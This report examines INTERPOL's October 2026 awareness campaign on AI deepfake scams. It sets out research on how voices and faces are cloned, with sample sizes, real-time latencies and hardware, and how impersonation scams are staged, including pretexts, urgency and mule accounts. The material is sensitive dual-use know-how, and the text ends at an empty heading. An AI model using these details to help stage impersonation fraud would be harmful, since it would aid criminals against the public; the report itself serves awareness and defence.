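# INTERPOL's October 2026 public awareness campaign on AI deepfake scams

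## What INTERPOL launched and where it came from

INTERPOL, the International Criminal Police Organization, launched a public awareness campaign on 19 October 2026 about scams in which criminals use artificial intelligence (AI) to copy a person's face or voice. The campaign mainly consists of three short AI-generated videos about how such copies can help criminals obtain money or personal information. The Cyprus police joined in the same day with their own warning. More press reports followed on 20 October, and one emphasized the "safe word", a word that a family agrees on in advance and asks for when unsure who is calling.

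### INTERPOL and its Innovation Centre

INTERPOL links the national police forces of its member countries but has no power to arrest anyone. When a suspect or stolen money crosses a border, INTERPOL carries requests and information between the countries' police, and the officers who receive them decide what to do under their own law. *Forged Realities*, INTERPOL's study of AI-made media and crime in Southeast Asia, briefly describes its main tools for this. They are a secure communications network that connects police in all member countries, and notices, which are alerts that members use to share information about crimes. A purple notice asks for or passes on details of criminals' methods, and INTERPOL proposes in the study to issue such notices about new uses of AI-made media.

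The Innovation Centre in Singapore is INTERPOL's office for new technology. *Project SynthWave*, INTERPOL's description of one of its programmes, describes the centre as a "hub for global dialogue on emerging technologies". The centre does research, brings police together with companies and academics, and writes guidelines and training for officers. Its director, Toshinobu Yasuhira, spoke for the October campaign.

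Most of this work is aimed at police officers, but the campaign addresses the general public, with whom INTERPOL has little direct contact. Someone who gets a strange call from a "grandson" will ring a bank or the local police, and has probably never looked at INTERPOL's website. A warning from Singapore therefore relies heavily on national police forces and news outlets to repeat it.

### Synthetic media, deepfakes and related terms

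INTERPOL's project papers use the broad term "synthetic media" for images, video, audio or text that AI has wholly or partly generated or manipulated. The term covers a portrait of a person who never existed, a machine-written product review and a film in which software has altered one face, and most synthetic media has nothing to do with crime.

Deepfakes are one kind of synthetic media. INTERPOL's *Forged Realities* takes its definition from the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which covers image, audio or video content that is generated or manipulated by AI, resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events, and would falsely appear authentic. A cartoon of a prime minister is not a deepfake, because nobody would mistake it for footage. An AI-written e-mail in the prime minister's name is not one either, because the definition leaves out text, though the e-mail still counts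 as synthetic media.

A voice clone is artificial speech that software makes from recordings of a person to sound like them. When a criminal uses one to impersonate that person, it is an audio deepfake.

Social engineering is a much older idea. It means manipulating people into acting against their own interest, without breaking into their systems. A con artist who phones an office, claims to be from the IT department and asks for a password is doing social engineering without AI. INTERPOL counts romance scams (a feigned courtship that ends in requests for money) and sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) as social engineering. The campaign is about what happens when people who already use these methods get hold of synthetic media.

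INTERPOL uses these terms more loosely when it addresses the public. Its announcement of the campaign describes synthetic media as "commonly known as 'deepfakes'", although deepfakes are only one kind of synthetic media. This is harmless for most purposes, but it blurs one of the situations the campaign warns about, the online relationship, because the partner may not be a copy of any real person.

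### The release of 19 October

INTERPOL (2026) announced the campaign from Singapore, with a line about scammers who use generative AI to mimic friends, colleagues and loved ones. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns it has learned in existing material. INTERPOL says the campaign aims to highlight the growing risk of scams that target the public with AI-generated or AI-altered media, and the videos show how criminals can carry out these scams.

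The videos are themselves AI-generated, so a viewer who finds the people in them convincing learns something about what a scammer could put on a screen. The demonstration is limited, because a police organisation can take its time over a short film and discard bad versions until it has a good one, whereas a criminal on a video call has to keep up the pretence while the victim responds. A finished film also can't show how much money, skill or source material went into it, which the accompanying text covers.

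That text describes three situations: a video call from a supposed colleague who asks for a bank transfer, a call from a family member who appears to be in difficulty, and an online relationship that seems genuine. According to The North Africa Post's *INTERPOL Warns Against AI Deepfake Scams* (2026), the scammers aim to take money or sensitive personal information from the target.

In all of these cases the victim makes the transfer or gives up the information personally, so the criminal does not need a stolen password or access to the bank's computers. This is a reasonable ground for a campaign aimed at ordinary people, because the scam depends on a decision somebody makes under a false belief, and a warning might conceivably reach that person first.

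The situations make different demands on the technology. The fake colleague has to look and sound right on screen to someone who may see the real one every day. For the relative in trouble, a voice is enough, and distress or a bad line will explain away many flaws. For the online partner, INTERPOL notes in *Forged Realities* that romance scammers assume either real or fabricated identities. If the identity is fabricated, the victim can't follow advice to check with the real person, because there isn't one.

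INTERPOL also gives a longer list of crimes that now involve synthetic media: investment scams, impersonation, romance scams, sextortion, deepfake pornography and disinformation. Not all of these are scams, since deepfake pornography can harm its target without anyone losing money, and disinformation may be meant to influence votes. Judging by its title and examples, the campaign is concerned with the crimes in which a criminal deceives someone to get money or information from them.

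### What INTERPOL claimed about the threat

Four claims carry the argument of the release, and INTERPOL's own research offers some check on three of them.

INTERPOL states that generative AI applications, "and the large language models that power them", are improving by the day and no longer require significant technical skill or investment. Large language models generate text, however, and copying a face or voice usually takes other models, trained on images or recorded speech. Cases that INTERPOL had already collected in *Forged Realities* still support the claim about skill. They include school students in Singapore in 2024, and a teenage boy in Malaysia in 2025, who were accused of making sexually explicit deepfakes of schoolmates. Teenagers making deepfakes with ordinary equipment is strong evidence of a low technical barrier, but these cases involved images and similar material, and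 they don't show that it is equally easy to fake a colleague's likeness on a live video call.

INTERPOL says these tools can convincingly reproduce a real person's face or voice from a small amount of content found online, but it does not specify how many seconds of recording or how many photographs that means. An earlier case from Thailand, also in *Forged Realities*, shows the method in use. In 2022 the Thai police warned that "call centre" gangs were making deepfakes from publicly available footage of police officers and using them to convince victims that the police were on the video call. But officers who appear in public footage have more material available to copy than many private people do, so the case is weak evidence of how well the method would work on someone who posts one photo a year.

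According to the release, synthetic media crime was also once a threat mainly to public figures and "now increasingly targets private citizens". But private citizens have been the targets of this kind of fraud all along. When scammers circulated a deepfake of the former Singaporean prime minister Lee Hsien Loong promoting an investment scheme, the people in danger of losing their savings were private citizens. The change may be that scammers now impersonate private citizens more often. INTERPOL's 2025 consultations with Southeast Asian police only partly support this, since police still mentioned the impersonation of public figures most often, followed by the impersonation of civilians. The consultations suggest that the older form has not gone away, but they can hardly refute a claim about a trend in 2026, because they took place earlier and recorded how often police mentioned a threat,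 which is a rough measure.

The last claim is that public understanding of how criminals can use deepfakes "remains low". An awareness campaign depends on this premise, but INTERPOL cites no survey or figure to support it. *Forged Realities* makes a similar point as a possible explanation for why police in the region see synthetic media as a serious threat but register very few cases. It suggests that some victims may know too little about the technology to recognise that they have been dealing with a fake. Its other explanations are that police forces have no separate category for such offences and file them under identity theft, defamation or cybercrime in general, and that officers themselves may not know enough to register a complaint properly. These explanations are all plausible, but none of them measures what the public knows.

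### Yasuhira's statements

The North Africa Post quoted Yasuhira as saying, "AI is erasing the tell-tale signs of a scam". He named spelling mistakes, inconsistent branding and clumsy formatting as red flags that are fast disappearing.

These faults appear in written messages, so they can't expose a phone call that imitates a grandson's voice. Yasuhira was evidently thinking of fraud in general, including emails from fake banks, which a language model can now write without mistakes in any major language. This wider view is useful because people who have learned to look for bad grammar are losing that protection at about the same time as a familiar voice stops being proof of who is calling.

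He added that "anyone can fall victim to these scams, regardless of age, region, or sector". It is hard to dispute that anyone could, but this does not mean that a pensioner, a company's finance director and a student face the same criminals or are equally likely to lose money. Public campaigns have a reason to speak this way, because people who believe that only the gullible fall for scams do not think a warning concerns them.

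Yasuhira also said that INTERPOL's work on the subject should give police and the public the knowledge and resources to "recognize these threats" and act before the damage is done. This fits a little awkwardly with his remark about vanishing signs. If the flaws in the message are disappearing, people have to recognise a scam by something else, presumably the situation, such as a sudden need for money, a transfer outside the usual routine, or a demand to act quickly. The release is consistent with that reading, since it describes situations and doesn't list visual glitches to look for.

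### Who gave which advice

*Palabra segura contra deepfakes* (Cámara Ríos, 2026), an article on the Mexican news site La Verdad Noticias, gives the campaign's slogan in English as "Wait. Validate. Don't take the bait" and in a Spanish version that translates as "Wait. Verify. Don't fall into the trap". The advice is to delay and check, rather than to judge whether a face looks right.

The same article is the source for the safe word. Cámara Ríos describes it as a secret phrase or question that people agree on with family or close friends to confirm an identity during a suspicious call, and states that INTERPOL recommends it in the campaign. The article then covers how a family can create a safe word, what to do during a possible deepfake call, why deepfakes deceive more effectively, and what to do after paying.

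The claim that INTERPOL recommends a safe word rests on a single article, by Cámara Ríos, as does the slogan. The North Africa Post's report, which otherwise follows the release closely, includes the three situations and Yasuhira's statements but no advice. Cámara Ríos may well be right, since the attribution is specific and appears in the article's opening sentence. But the safe word was already common advice before October 2026, and a journalist writing about the campaign could easily have added it from elsewhere.

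Cámara Ríos also reports that INTERPOL warned of criminals who use urgency, family emergencies and requests for bank transfers to pressure victims. The family emergencies and transfers match situations in the release. Urgency explains the slogan's first word, because a ten-minute pause can defeat a scam that works only while the victim is hurrying, however good the fake is.

### The warning in Cyprus

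The Cyprus police issued their warning on Monday 19 October, the day of the launch. According to the Cyprus News Agency (ΚΥΠΕ) report *Προσοχή στις ηλεκτρονικές απάτες συστήνει η Αστυνομία* (2026), the police said they were taking part in INTERPOL's international information campaign and urged the public to be particularly careful about new forms of electronic fraud. In these, criminals use AI to create or alter images, video and sound to mislead people and extract money or personal information.

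An English-language account, Cyprus Mail's *Police warn of AI deepfake scams as relatives, friends impersonated* (2026), followed within half an hour. It gave more prominence to the copied faces and voices of loved ones and colleagues, and also presented the warning as part of the INTERPOL campaign.

The Cypriot police's appeal is in substance INTERPOL's message, and it likewise pairs "create" with "alter" and money with personal information. The police's contribution was to deliver the message in Greek, through the national news agency, as the force to which people would report a fraud. They announced their participation on the afternoon of the launch, so they had probably known about it for a while, and INTERPOL may have sent material to its members beforehand.

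Cyprus is also far from Southeast Asia, where INTERPOL has done most of its recent work on synthetic media, concentrating on nine countries. The campaign looks like an attempt to bring the subject to all of INTERPOL's members.

### Earlier campaigns

INTERPOL regularly runs public campaigns that highlight major forms of cybercrime and offer tips on how to stay safe, according to *Awareness campaigns*, a page on its website. Earlier campaigns include #JustOneClick, in 2021, and #YouMayBeNext, which dealt with digital extortion: sextortion, ransomware (malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and distributed denial-of-service attacks, in which criminals flood a website with traffic until it stops working.

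The closest forerunner is Think Twice, a campaign that INTERPOL launched from Lyon on 3 December 2024 and ran until 19 December. It also used a series of short videos. INTERPOL (2024) aimed it at vulnerable individuals and organisations and focused on five growing threats: ransomware, malware, phishing (messages that trick people into giving up credentials or opening a harmful link), generative AI scams and romance baiting. The advice included verifying a contact in person.

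Much of the 2026 campaign was therefore already present in 2024. The 2024 list included AI scams and, under another name, romance fraud. Both campaign titles, "think twice" and "wait, validate", amount to advice to slow down. But in 2024 generative AI scams were only one of five items, and INTERPOL illustrated the growth of online crime with figures for other items, citing a 70 per cent rise in ransomware attacks in the past year and a rise of more than 30 per cent in malware attacks. By October 2026 the whole campaign was about AI, and romance fraud was included as one of the ways criminals use it.

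### From *Beyond Illusions* to SynthWave PLUS

Alongside the public campaigns, INTERPOL had been producing work on synthetic media for police. It began in June 2024 with *Beyond Illusions*, a background paper that introduced officers to the technology and the threats it poses. INTERPOL treats that paper as the foundation for its later work.

Project SynthWave ran from March 2025 to February 2026 with funding from the government of Japan. The participants were Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. INTERPOL planned a strategic meeting for the nine countries to compare their experience, followed by a research study, a forum with outside experts, and finally guidelines to help police detect and deal with synthetic media. It also planned to establish protocols for authenticating digital evidence, which police need when they have to show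 a court that a recording is genuine, but the project's list of activities did not include informing the public.

*Forged Realities* came out of this sequence. INTERPOL gathered material for the study during 2025 through interviews, visits, written questionnaires and consultations, starting with the strategic meeting in April. It presented the main findings at a conference in Tokyo in October. Yasuhira wrote the foreword. The study was written for police officers, and a notice in it restricts it to their use, although the file is on INTERPOL's public website.

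The study describes several years of deepfake warnings from police forces, ministries and banks across Southeast Asia, which in hindsight look like possible models for the October campaign. Their styles varied widely. After their 2022 alert about false officers, the Thai police predicted in December 2023 that deepfake scams would surge in the coming year. In the Philippines, the government's cybercrime centre used its Facebook page to debunk fakes already circulating, while police officers went from village to village to talk about new types of crime. After its name and logo were misused, Brunei's central bank issued a press release about fake news items and advised people to verify sources.

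Singapore went furthest. Its police, monetary authority and cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory about criminals who impersonate senior executives to get employees to transfer company funds, much like the supposed colleague in INTERPOL's 2026 release. Posters went up in underground stations, and the government set up ScamShield, which has a helpline, an app and a website. The cybersecurity agency also taught people three steps for dealing with a suspected deepfake: assess the message, analyse the sound and picture, and authenticate the content with tools. This requires considerably more of the public than INTERPOL's slogan does, because people can follow "wait, validate" by checking whether the request is real, without examining the recording.

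INTERPOL's study *Forged Realities* concluded that awareness of synthetic media crime needed to be raised among the public and police at all levels, especially the frontline officers whom victims meet first. Its formal recommendations cover training for police, judges and prosecutors, clearer guidelines, and partnerships with companies and experts, but do not include a public campaign.

Project SynthWave PLUS succeeded Project SynthWave in March 2026 and is due to run until February 2027. It again has Japanese funding and involves the same nine countries. INTERPOL says it builds on SynthWave with more practical and targeted support. INTERPOL's *Project SynthWave PLUS* lists four activities: global research on synthetic media threats, awareness-raising, training for police, and cooperation between police, industry and academia.

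It is unclear whether the October campaign is part of the awareness-raising work planned under SynthWave PLUS, and so whether Japan paid for it. The campaign clearly draws on the centre's expertise. It also falls within the project's dates and covers the same subject, and Yasuhira directs the centre behind the project. But the project description refers to support for law enforcement and mentions awareness alongside learning opportunities for officers, so it could mean awareness among police as easily as among the public. INTERPOL was also running public campaigns before either SynthWave project began, and could have produced three videos about deepfakes without them.

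## How a face or a voice is copied

INTERPOL says AI tools can copy a face or voice from a small amount of online content, but does not specify how much. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that a few seconds of clear speech are enough to produce a recognisable voice, and a single photograph is enough to produce a moving face. The results depend heavily on the quality of the material, and some methods are still too slow for a live call.

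### From a recording to new speech

A voice clone starts with a recording of the person. The recording does not have to contain any of the words the clone will say later.

A speaker encoder then turns the recording into a list of numbers that describes how the voice sounds, whatever the person is saying. In *Zero-VC*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain one way to do this. A neural network (software that learns a task from examples) describes each short slice of the recording in numbers, and the encoder averages these descriptions, giving more weight to the slices that best distinguish one speaker from another. The list is the same length however long the recording is. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer*, Mikheev, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) tested a system that uses a list of 1,024 numbers. Some systems use the encoded recording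 itself, either alongside the list or instead of it.

Next, a larger model combines this information with the text and produces new speech in a compressed form. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026) describes a Turkish system that produces 0.16 seconds of sound at a time, with each piece based on the text and the sound so far. Finally, a decoder expands the compressed speech into a waveform, a series of 48,000 values per second that a loudspeaker can play.

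The recording of the person can be so short because the model has already learned to speak from other material. In the Turkish case, this was more than 18,000 hours of speech, most of it artificial. The recording only has to supply what distinguishes that person's voice. But five seconds of cheerful talk can't show how someone sounds when frightened, so the model fills that in from how other speakers typically sound.

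### How much speech is enough

Microsoft researchers reported in January 2023 that their system could copy a voice from a three-second recording. Since copying a voice from a short sample is not new, the more recent papers are mainly useful for showing how much a longer or cleaner recording improves the copy.

Researchers usually measure the likeness with a separate network built to verify speakers, as *MiniMax-Speech (2025)* describes. The network turns the copy and a genuine recording into two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, and the score is the cosine similarity between them:

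similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The score is 1 if the two lists point in exactly the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

In a small test with four speakers, Saygili and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.56 for voices cloned from five seconds of sample and 0.64 to 0.67 for those cloned from 20 to 30 seconds. Their company's check for whether two recordings come from the same person requires a score of 0.45, and it wrongly accepted only 0.45 per cent of pairs from different speakers. If the check uses the same measure as the cloning test, which seems likely, the average five-second clone would pass.

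Longer samples did not help this model, which got almost half of the characters in the text wrong when given 60 seconds of speech. To use more speech, the company trains a small add-on for one voice on one to five minutes of recordings. The training takes about two minutes and raised similarity from about 0.66 to 0.77. Someone with many videos online can therefore be copied more closely than someone who appears in one short clip.

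Human ratings level off in a similar way. In *MambaVoiceCloning (2026)*, listeners rated copies made from two-second samples 3.87 out of 5 for similarity on average, against 4.02 for six seconds and 4.03 for eight. The gain from two seconds to six is somewhat larger than the margin of error of about 0.1 on each rating, but small on a five-point scale, and going from six seconds to eight adds almost nothing. A scammer with only two seconds of audio would get a slightly weaker copy, so keeping samples that short offers little protection.

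Comparing scores across papers is risky because they depend on the verification network used. Mikheev and colleagues ran the same cloned speech through three networks and got 0.77, 0.87 and 0.94. So the scores of 0.70 for English and 0.77 for Chinese in *Confucius4-TTS (2026)* don't show that its clones are better than the Turkish ones. The paper also reports scores above 0.72 in a further test of 11 languages, which shows that the technique works well beyond English.

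Background noise can harm a voice copy more than a short sample does. When the noise was only 12 decibels below the speech, the Turkish model skipped between 29 and 49 per cent of the words. *When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises (2026)* found no consistent benefit from longer samples, some of which the researchers had pieced together from shorter clips, and concluded that a clean, continuous recording matters more than length. This limits INTERPOL's claim, because much of what people post has music, wind or other voices in it. Mikheev and colleagues used studio recordings, and Saygili and colleagues used speech corpora, so their results are probably better than a criminal would get from a holiday video.

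Other faults depend on the system. When an English speaker's voice was cloned to speak Turkish, it scored only 0.41 for similarity, though a larger model reached 0.64. In a separate test, 10 of 96 sentences containing digits lost an amount, a date or another essential detail, even after software had written the numbers out as words. Such errors make it harder to have a clone dictate an account number, but a scammer can listen to a prepared message before using it and regenerate it if it is wrong.

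*ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a publicly released voice-cloning model that runs in real time on a laptop or smartphone. Commercial services do not always check who owns a voice. For clones from a short sample, Saygili and colleagues' company only asks users to state that they have the speaker's consent.

### Typed text and live speech

The process described so far reads typed text aloud, and it can start quickly. The Turkish service produces the first sound of a cloned voice in about a tenth of a second. During a phone call, though, a person or a program has to write each reply first, and a person typing would leave suspicious pauses.

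Voice conversion avoids this. A person speaks into a microphone, and software replaces the sound of their voice with someone else's. One part of the system extracts the words and melody of the speech, leaving out as much of the speaker's own voice as possible. A decoder then combines the result with the numerical summary of the target's voice.

To work live, the software has to convert each fragment of speech before the speaker finishes the sentence. *Conan* (2025) reports a delay of 37 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, and *SynthVC* (Guo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) reports 77 milliseconds. The system in *MeanVC* (2025) takes about 212 milliseconds on a single core of a server processor, including 160 spent waiting for enough sound to process. Li and colleagues report only 20 milliseconds, but that figure excludes computing time, so it isn't comparable with the others. The phone network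 adds further delay, but even a fifth of a second is easy to mistake for a mediocre connection.

Live voice conversion gives up some quality for speed. Guo and colleagues write that it often leaves traces of the original speaker and makes the speech sound less natural. Li and colleagues' system scored 0.52 for similarity to the target and 0.17 for similarity to the person talking, and listeners rated its likeness to the target at 3.88 out of 5.

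Investigators may be able to use the remaining traces. *Expose Your Disguise (2026)* describes a method that correctly identified the person behind converted speech in 80 per cent of cases when it had one recording of each candidate, and in 96 per cent when it had 20. The police would need a recording of the suspect to compare, and the method largely failed when it had only one second of converted speech.

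Voice conversion also keeps the caller's choice of words and much of their intonation, so a stranger who has never heard the grandson talk will sound like him but won't have his way of speaking.

### Three ways to copy a face

Face swapping puts one person's face onto a video of someone else, keeping the expression, gaze, head position and lighting from that video. On a live call, the video would be the scammer's own webcam feed. Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* that early systems had to be retrained for each pair of faces, but current ones can work from one image of the person to be copied.

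Luo and colleagues compared several swapping methods on one high-end gaming graphics card. The fastest, which treats each frame as a separate picture, produced almost 29 frames per second, about the rate of an ordinary video call, with a delay of 0.05 seconds. Methods of this kind can flicker because nothing ties one frame to the next. Diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture, can process many frames together and so produce steadier video. The four existing diffusion models tested were too slow for a conversation, with fewer than two frames per second and delays of between 3 and 45 seconds.

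The researchers' own diffusion method reached 21 frames per second and stayed stable for videos of up to ten minutes. It still had a delay of 1.8 seconds, so a scammer who held back the sound to match the lips would give every answer almost two seconds late. The fast frame-by-frame method matched the copied face more closely, with a similarity of 0.74 against 0.58, although the researchers found its results less realistic. Anyone swapping faces live therefore still has to choose between a quick picture with more visible faults and a smoother one that lags.

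A second approach animates a still photograph, using speech or another person's movements to drive the animation (*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*, 2026). *AVTR-1* (Kravtsov, Ziganshin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses speech. For each frame, it calculates 42 numbers that set the rotation of the head and the movement of the brows, eyes and mouth, then warps the photograph to match. A mid-range gaming card took 0.16 seconds to make 0.2 seconds of video, which is fast enough for a call, but two other gaming cards were slightly too slow.

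Even someone who posts one photo a year can therefore probably be copied. *FiCA* (Youwang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) goes further and builds an animatable three-dimensional head from one casual portrait in about five seconds. But one photograph doesn't show the other side of the face or the person's usual smile, so the software has to make those up. A close relative is more likely to notice the difference than a colleague from another office.

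The third approach generates the whole picture, including the body and background. Until recently, a single clip could take minutes or hours. *LiveAnimate (2026)* reports almost 20 frames per second from one image of a person, but on two data-centre chips, which are far more expensive than a gaming card. Zhu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-LiveAvatar*, generate video and sound together at about 22 frames per second on one such chip, up from 0.6 for the model they started from. In video from two rival systems they tested, colours and shapes became badly distorted within a minute, and one system also produced stray hands. Their own system works from a written description, so by itself it shows an invented person rather than a copy of a real one.

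All three approaches can therefore run live in some form, and face swapping and photo animation can do so on home equipment. Someone making a recorded clip can also use the slower methods, because speed hardly matters.

### What large language models contribute

The campaign release states that large language models power these tools, which is accurate for the text that scammers produce. CybersecAsia reports that scammers use large language models to write job advertisements that lure people into forced labour in scam centres, and use free AI tools to communicate with victims in the victims' own languages.

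A language model can also hold the conversation in place of a human. Kravtsov and colleagues give an illustrative breakdown of the 1.76 seconds an automated video caller would need to respond. The language model takes 0.65 seconds and the animation system takes 0.45 seconds. Other software takes 0.3 seconds to transcribe what the person said and recognise that they have finished, and 0.12 seconds to start producing speech. Most of the remaining time is spent sending and playing the sound and picture. In *InteractiveAvatar (2026)*, the language model's spoken reply takes 1.6 of the 2.6 seconds before the first frame appears.

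INTERPOL's wording is partly right for voices. Some speech systems have the same basic design as a language model and predict the next piece of sound much as a chatbot predicts the next word. The Turkish system is one of these, and *When Fine-Tuning Fails and when it Generalises* adapts an existing text model to produce speech. These systems still need a separate decoder to make the waveform, and Li and colleagues' live converter does not use a language model to generate its speech.

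The wording is wrong for faces, because image and video models do the swapping. In Kravtsov and colleagues' system, the component that animates a portrait neither interprets speech nor writes replies. Preventing chatbots from writing scam scripts therefore does not stop someone who already has a face-swapping program and can do the talking themselves.

### Copies, inventions and a replayed message

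INTERPOL distinguishes realistic avatars from reproductions of a real person. Software can invent both faces and voices. Saygili and colleagues, for example, generated 2,752 voices from written descriptions for their training data. An online partner whose face and voice are both invented is therefore synthetic media but not a deepfake.

In October 2026 the Singapore Police Force's *Police Advisory On Fake Advertisements Of AI-Generated Police Officers* (2026) warned of Facebook advertisements in which AI-generated officers promoted services for recovering money lost to scams. The European Union's definition of a deepfake covers existing "entities" as well as people, so these pictures arguably qualify even if every face is invented, because the police force is real.

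Someone who imitates a relative's voice unaided may be committing the same fraud, but the imitation falls outside the definition of a deepfake because without AI there is no synthetic media. If the mimic speaks through voice conversion software, the result is a deepfake.

A genuine recording is a harder case. Suppose a man once left his grandmother a message saying he had been in an accident and needed her to call. Years later, a scammer gets hold of it and plays it to her from an unknown number. The scammer is lying only about when the man said it and who is calling. The voice is his and AI has changed nothing, so the message is neither synthetic media nor a deepfake.

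Cutting the message with ordinary editing software would not make it a deepfake. If the scammer used AI to insert a new sum of money in the grandson's voice, it would become one, since partial alteration is enough. Using AI only to remove background noise is less clear. On a literal reading that is AI manipulation, but the grandson still said every word, so it would be odd to call the result a fake of him.

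Unlike a clone, a replayed message can't say anything new. Saygili and colleagues' company relies on this when a customer orders the closer type of clone. The owner of the voice has 15 minutes to read a random sentence, chosen from about three million. An old recording is very unlikely to contain it. A clone could read the sentence, so the company also blocks its own service from producing it, but someone could still use another cloning system.

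## How the impersonation scams work

In an impersonation scam, a criminal poses as someone the victim trusts in order to obtain money or information. INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026) treats it as social engineering, along with romance scams, investment scams and business email compromise. In business email compromise, the criminal typically writes as a firm's executive or supplier.

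Criminals can use a cloned voice or a swapped face to impersonate someone, but they still need a believable story and a way to collect the money. Con artists had ways to do both long before generative AI. Neal Jetton, INTERPOL's cybercrime director, similarly says in CNA's *AI supercharging online scams across Asia, warns Interpol's cybercrime chief* (2026) that AI does not necessarily create new types of crime, but increases the scale and efficiency of existing ones. The documented cases mostly support him, although it is often unclear whether the criminals used AI at all.

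### The parts of the scam

A fraud in Singapore in April 2026 followed most of the usual steps of an impersonation scam, though the published account does not mention AI. According to Mothership's *Scammers tricked S'pore-based firm CEO into authorising S$46.5 million transfer* (2026), a news report based on a police statement, someone posing as the chairman of a firm's headquarters called the firm's chief executive on WhatsApp on 9 April and put him in charge of an acquisition. The chief executive had his chief financial officer arrange the funding, and between 13 and 17 April the firm sent US$36.3 million to two accounts at a Singapore bank. He discovered the fraud on 17 April, when he asked the real chairman about the acquisition.

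Scammers first choose a target who can pay and has some reason to believe the story. A chief executive can order a large transfer and expects to hear from the chairman. Mothership's *Fake Zoom call with PM Wong* (2026) reports that in another Singapore scam, criminals posing as the prime minister's staff approached business people who had dealt with government officials before.

Next, the scammers gather material. Any impostor needs facts, such as who reports to whom in a company or whether a woman has a grown-up daughter. Scammers who use AI to copy a face or voice also need recordings of the person, which are easy to get if that person has posted videos.

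AI makes the biggest difference in creating the false identity. Without it, scammers can use a profile photo, a forged letter or a misleading address. Mothership reports that a commodity trading firm sent US$6.6 million to a false account in Oman because of an email from an address that differed from its supplier's by two swapped letters. AI adds a face and voice, which people used to take as good proof of identity.

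The pretext is the reason the scammers give for the payment, such as bail or a secret acquisition. A language model can write and translate the messages, but the stories are old. The scammers then use urgency and secrecy to keep the victim from checking the story. They may set a deadline or have the victim sign a non-disclosure agreement, neither of which requires any technology.

Finally, scammers collect cash by courier or have the victim pay into a mule account, a bank account that someone opens or lends for criminals to use. They then move the money quickly, often abroad. In *Hong Kong police arrest 71 over stooge accounts*, Ma describes a police operation against people who ran such accounts. In the largest case, a senior director had sent HK$134 million to criminals posing as the company's chief executive.

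AI can also help criminals launder the money, although the campaign's three situations do not show this. INTERPOL's *Forged Realities* reports that a criminal ring in Vietnam laundered an estimated US$39 million in seven months by using AI-generated identities to get past banks' checks. A scam can therefore depend on AI even if the impostor never used it to deceive the victim.

### A relative in trouble

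In July 2025, Sharon Brightwell, a recent retiree in Dover, Florida, lost $15,000 after a call she believed was from her daughter.

Brightwell answered the phone and heard a young woman sobbing. The number looked like her daughter's, according to WFLA's *Hillsborough woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice* (2025), a local television report. In FOX 13's *Dover woman loses $15K after scammers used artificial intelligence to impersonate daughter*, the caller said she was using a different number because the police had taken her phone. She said she had been texting while driving and had hit a pregnant woman.

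A man then came on the line and said he was the daughter's lawyer and that she was in custody. He asked whether Brightwell could manage $15,000 in cash for bail. "Not really, but yes," she replied, according to her account in The Independent's *Woman conned out of $15K after AI clones daughter’s voice*. He told her not to tell the bank what the money was for, saying this could affect her daughter's credit.

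She withdrew the cash and put it in a box, as instructed, and a driver came to the house to collect it. She told FOX 13 that she felt sick as she watched the car leave.

In another call, the caller said that the unborn child had died, but that the family would not sue if Brightwell paid a further $30,000. Her grandson had been with her the whole time and, according to his mother, was just as frightened. The reports differ on how they discovered the truth. WFLA reports that a family friend was on the phone with the grandson and then called Brightwell with her real daughter on the line. The Independent reports that the daughter texted her son during her lunch break at work, and that he then realised it was a scam.

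The scammers used the daughter's voice only briefly, to open the first call and establish that there was an emergency. The "lawyer", whose voice Brightwell had no way of recognising, demanded the bail money and explained how to pay it. The handover also let the scammers avoid a long conversation in the daughter's voice, which would have been much harder to fake than a few sobbed sentences.

An earlier Florida ring used almost the same story. *AG Moody Announces Arrest of Six Fraudsters for Stealing Nearly $250,000*, published by the Florida Attorney General's Office before Ashley Moody left office in January 2025, describes how callers told older people that a grandchild had hit a pregnant woman with a car and needed bail. The victims put cash in a box, and a ride-share driver who knew nothing of the fraud collected it. The callers then phoned some victims again to say that the woman had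 miscarried. One victim in Palm Bay paid $9,000, and then over $45,000 more as the story grew worse.

The announcement does not mention AI. It describes callers who posed as lawyers or legal representatives. They may not have needed anyone to play the grandchild, in which case the story was persuasive enough without a familiar voice.

### Whether the Florida voice was a clone

Brightwell is certain that she heard her daughter's voice. "I know my daughter's cry," she told WFLA. The family believes that the scammers cloned the voice from videos on Facebook or other social media. But FOX 13 reported that detectives had not publicly confirmed the use of AI, and *Sharon Brightwell*, an entry in the AI Incident Database's public catalogue of harms linked to AI, calls the scam an "alleged" AI-enabled one. The daughter has written that the clone sounded exactly like her, but she was at work and presumably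 never heard it, so the evidence for a clone is her mother's belief.

She could well be right, since a few seconds of clear speech are enough to make a recognisable copy of a voice. But she might have said the same about an ordinary impostor.

Crying hides much of what makes a voice distinctive by breaking up the rhythm of speech and changing the pitch, and a phone line removes more detail. A clone made from cheerful videos would probably not reproduce the daughter's own way of crying either. So the fact that Brightwell recognised the cry is weak evidence that the voice was cloned.

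She also had no reason to compare the voice with anything. The caller claimed to be her daughter, possibly calling from what looked like her daughter's number, and immediately reported a disaster. A mother who hears that wonders how badly her daughter is hurt and hardly stops to ask who is speaking. In other calls, the impostor may open with "Mom, it's me" and wait for the victim to supply the name.

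She also gave her description after the scam, when she knew the voice had not been her daughter's and had to explain why she had been so sure. Voice cloning is a natural explanation, and less embarrassing than having mistaken a stranger for her own child. An 83-year-old woman near Miami who had believed a caller was her son told reporters she had been made a fool of, according to Local 10 News' *‘Taken for a fool’* (2025).

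A recording of the call, or data from the scammers' computers or phones, might settle the matter. The grandson could help if he heard the first voice, but it's unclear from the reports whether he did.

### A colleague on a video call

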